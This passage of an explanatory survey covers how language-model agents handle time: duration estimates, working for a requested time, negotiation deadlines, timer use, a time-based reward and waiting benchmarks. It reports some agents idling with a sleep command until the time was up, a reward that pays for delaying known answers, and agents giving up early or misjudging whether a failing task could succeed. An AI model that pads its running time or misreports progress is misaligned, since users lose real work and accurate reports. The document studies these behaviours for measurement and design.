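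Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias in *BAGEN*. They replayed recorded runs and asked five models at each turn how much more they would need to finish, mostly in tokens. In all four test environments, every model guessed too low more often than too high. The two results are compatible because a model can underestimate tokens while overestimating time. Suppose it expects to write 2,000 tokens at 5 per second, but actually writes 4,000 at 80 per second. It has underestimated the tokens by half and overestimated the time eightfold. Neither study measured both quantities in the same runs, so this explanation is untested.

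### Agents with a set time to work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work on each task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different set time for each run. The longest was usually 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 per cent of the set time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
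|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |

Fable ran over on 79 per cent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 per cent of the longest, because it mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. Someone who saw only the overruns might mistake them for procrastination, or the early stops for haste. Fable followed requests more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

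In one run, the user asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, which it said it did to pace itself to the requested time. It started counting only from that check, and answered 15 minutes into the run.

The difference between the agents came mainly from the models. When the researchers swapped the agents' software on a smaller set of tasks, Fable was on time in 1 per cent of runs in Codex and 5 per cent in Claude Code. Astra fell from 61 per cent in Codex to 27 per cent in Claude Code, though the new runs used a different service, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers suggest that training on instructions about duration could teach this kind of control, but they didn't test it.

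The agents were told to use the full time, which is different from meeting a deadline. If the requested time had been a deadline with 5 per cent of slack, early finishes would have been fine, and the agents would have missed it in 34 to 48 per cent of runs. They differ much less by this measure than in how well they used the full time. A real deadline might also have led them to aim for an earlier finish.

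An agent could be on time without working the whole time. In 11 of the 49 on-time Astra runs on practical tasks, the agent was still making progress near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. For all three agents, asking for the longest time led to a higher score than asking for the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

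### Deadlines and budgets

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes. Each message used up time in proportion to its length. When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations. When each message also showed the time left, they reached one in 32 per cent. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the time left.

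The same model reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time when the limit was set in turns (five to nine) instead of minutes, so it could negotiate under a limit that it could count. Seeing the countdown helped, but a repeated message to act with urgency, with no numbers in it, led to more deals.

Asking the agents to keep track of the time themselves had mixed effects:

| Model | Limit stated once | Agent tracks the time | Time left shown each turn |
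|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

An agent may also fail to check the time when it has to call a tool to do so. In Ma, Li and colleagues' *Timely Machine* (2026), models had three quarters of their usual time to solve exam problems and could call a timer. GPT-5.1 called it on only 8 to 40 per cent of problems, depending on the exam, and finished 33 to 48 per cent on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every problem but finished only a third of the hardest maths problems on time.

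They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use time better, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its share of on-time answers was 52 to 56 per cent, compared with 30 to 48 per cent for the standard model of the same size. A late answer earned nothing. A correct answer at time t, with a limit of T, earned a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to

sin(πt / 2T).

The bonus was meant to encourage the model to use its whole budget, but it also rewards the model for delaying an answer it already has. A correct answer given halfway to the limit earns 71 per cent of the full bonus, so the model earns more by waiting until just before the limit. Sleeping until the time is up, as Astra sometimes did, would earn more under this reward than answering at once.

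A model trained without regard to a token budget may be unable to keep to one. In *Engagement Process* (2026), one such model was given a limit of 1,000 tokens and told to answer immediately. It answered 79 per cent of problems correctly, but only 28 per cent both correctly and within the limit.

An agent that can't finish within its budget should report this early. Lin and colleagues let models declare a task impossible at any turn. In runs that later failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Ending runs when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

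### Waiting for something to happen

Sometimes an agent can do nothing useful until a particular event occurs. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. In one task, the agent watches a share price and tells the user when it reaches $520. This task is an example of the response requirement, G(p → Fq), where p is the event and q is the agent's response. Each simulation lasts 10 minutes plus a 30-second grace period, so in practice the response has a deadline.

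The tasks come in three kinds:

- In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to notice the event and report it.
- In 42 active tasks, it also has to do something, such as open messages to find the information or apply for a job.
- In 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

Without the last kind, an agent that always reported an event just before time ran out would pass every passive task. An agent that waited forever would pass only the 20 tasks of that kind. A patient agent and a neglectful one can produce identical logs until the event occurs, but the benchmark's designers know when it occurs, so they can count inactivity as correct before the event and as a failure if it continues too long afterwards. A simple count of idle days, as in CoffeeBench, can't make this distinction.

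Maldaner and colleagues gave each agent one of two ways to wait. The "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The "wait_for" tool takes a condition and a maximum waiting time. It compares the page's text with an earlier copy about once a second and calls the model only to check new changes. The researchers also slowed the simulations to last 40 minutes for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models they tested.

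| GPT-5.4 | Tasks passed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, sleep | 68 | $1.17 | 42 s |
| 10 minutes, wait_for | 75 | $0.23 | 52 s |
| 40 minutes, sleep | 56 | $4.65 | 39 s |
| 40 minutes, wait_for | 69 | $0.48 | 55 s |

With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up early and reported that it had not found the event it was supposed to wait for. It failed six of the 20 tasks without an event, compared with one when it used wait_for. In the 40-minute version, most failures with sleep came from giving up early. Reaction times cover only successful runs, so they leave out runs in which the agent stopped too soon.

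Since the model was the same, its training alone can't explain the difference between the tools. The difference may come from how many times the agent has to decide whether to keep waiting. Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds, and GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep, compared with 6 with wait_for. If an agent had a 2 per cent chance of giving up at each check, it would give up in 11 per cent of runs with 6 checks and in 33 per cent of runs with 20.

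On active tasks, however, GPT-5.4 did worse with the wait_for tool than with sleep, passing 21 tasks instead of 25. This may be because a tool that monitors one page can miss information the agent has to click to see.

Acting at the right moment was even harder in *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in simulated phone apps where events happen independently of them. GPT-5 had the best overall result, passing 42 per cent of all tasks. Maldaner and colleagues report that it passed none of the tasks that depended on timing, and that the best model on those tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet, passed 8.5 per cent.

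### What a designer can state and check

A designer can replace "eventually" with a time limit for each wait, such as "finish every requested backup within 30 minutes". This is stricter than prompt LTL, which requires only that some bound exist, and a log can show whether the agent met the limit. The 30 minutes must run from the request. If the agent waits with a five-minute timeout that it can renew indefinitely, the total wait has no limit.

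The agent should see the clock without having to ask, and the negotiation results suggest that the clock's wording should be tested on the model being used. A separate clock should keep the official record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran theirs outside the agent's container, so the agent could check the time but couldn't change the measurement. With a visible clock, the agent also knows when the run will end, which allows last-second behaviour like the hopper's final leap.

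Finally, the designer has to decide what happens when time runs out. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, stops the agent and counts the run as a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission. That rule is easy to check but discards usable work. If the agent is writing a report, it may be better to accept the latest saved draft. A partial backup is unusable, so the database agent should keep the old copy and alert the operator.
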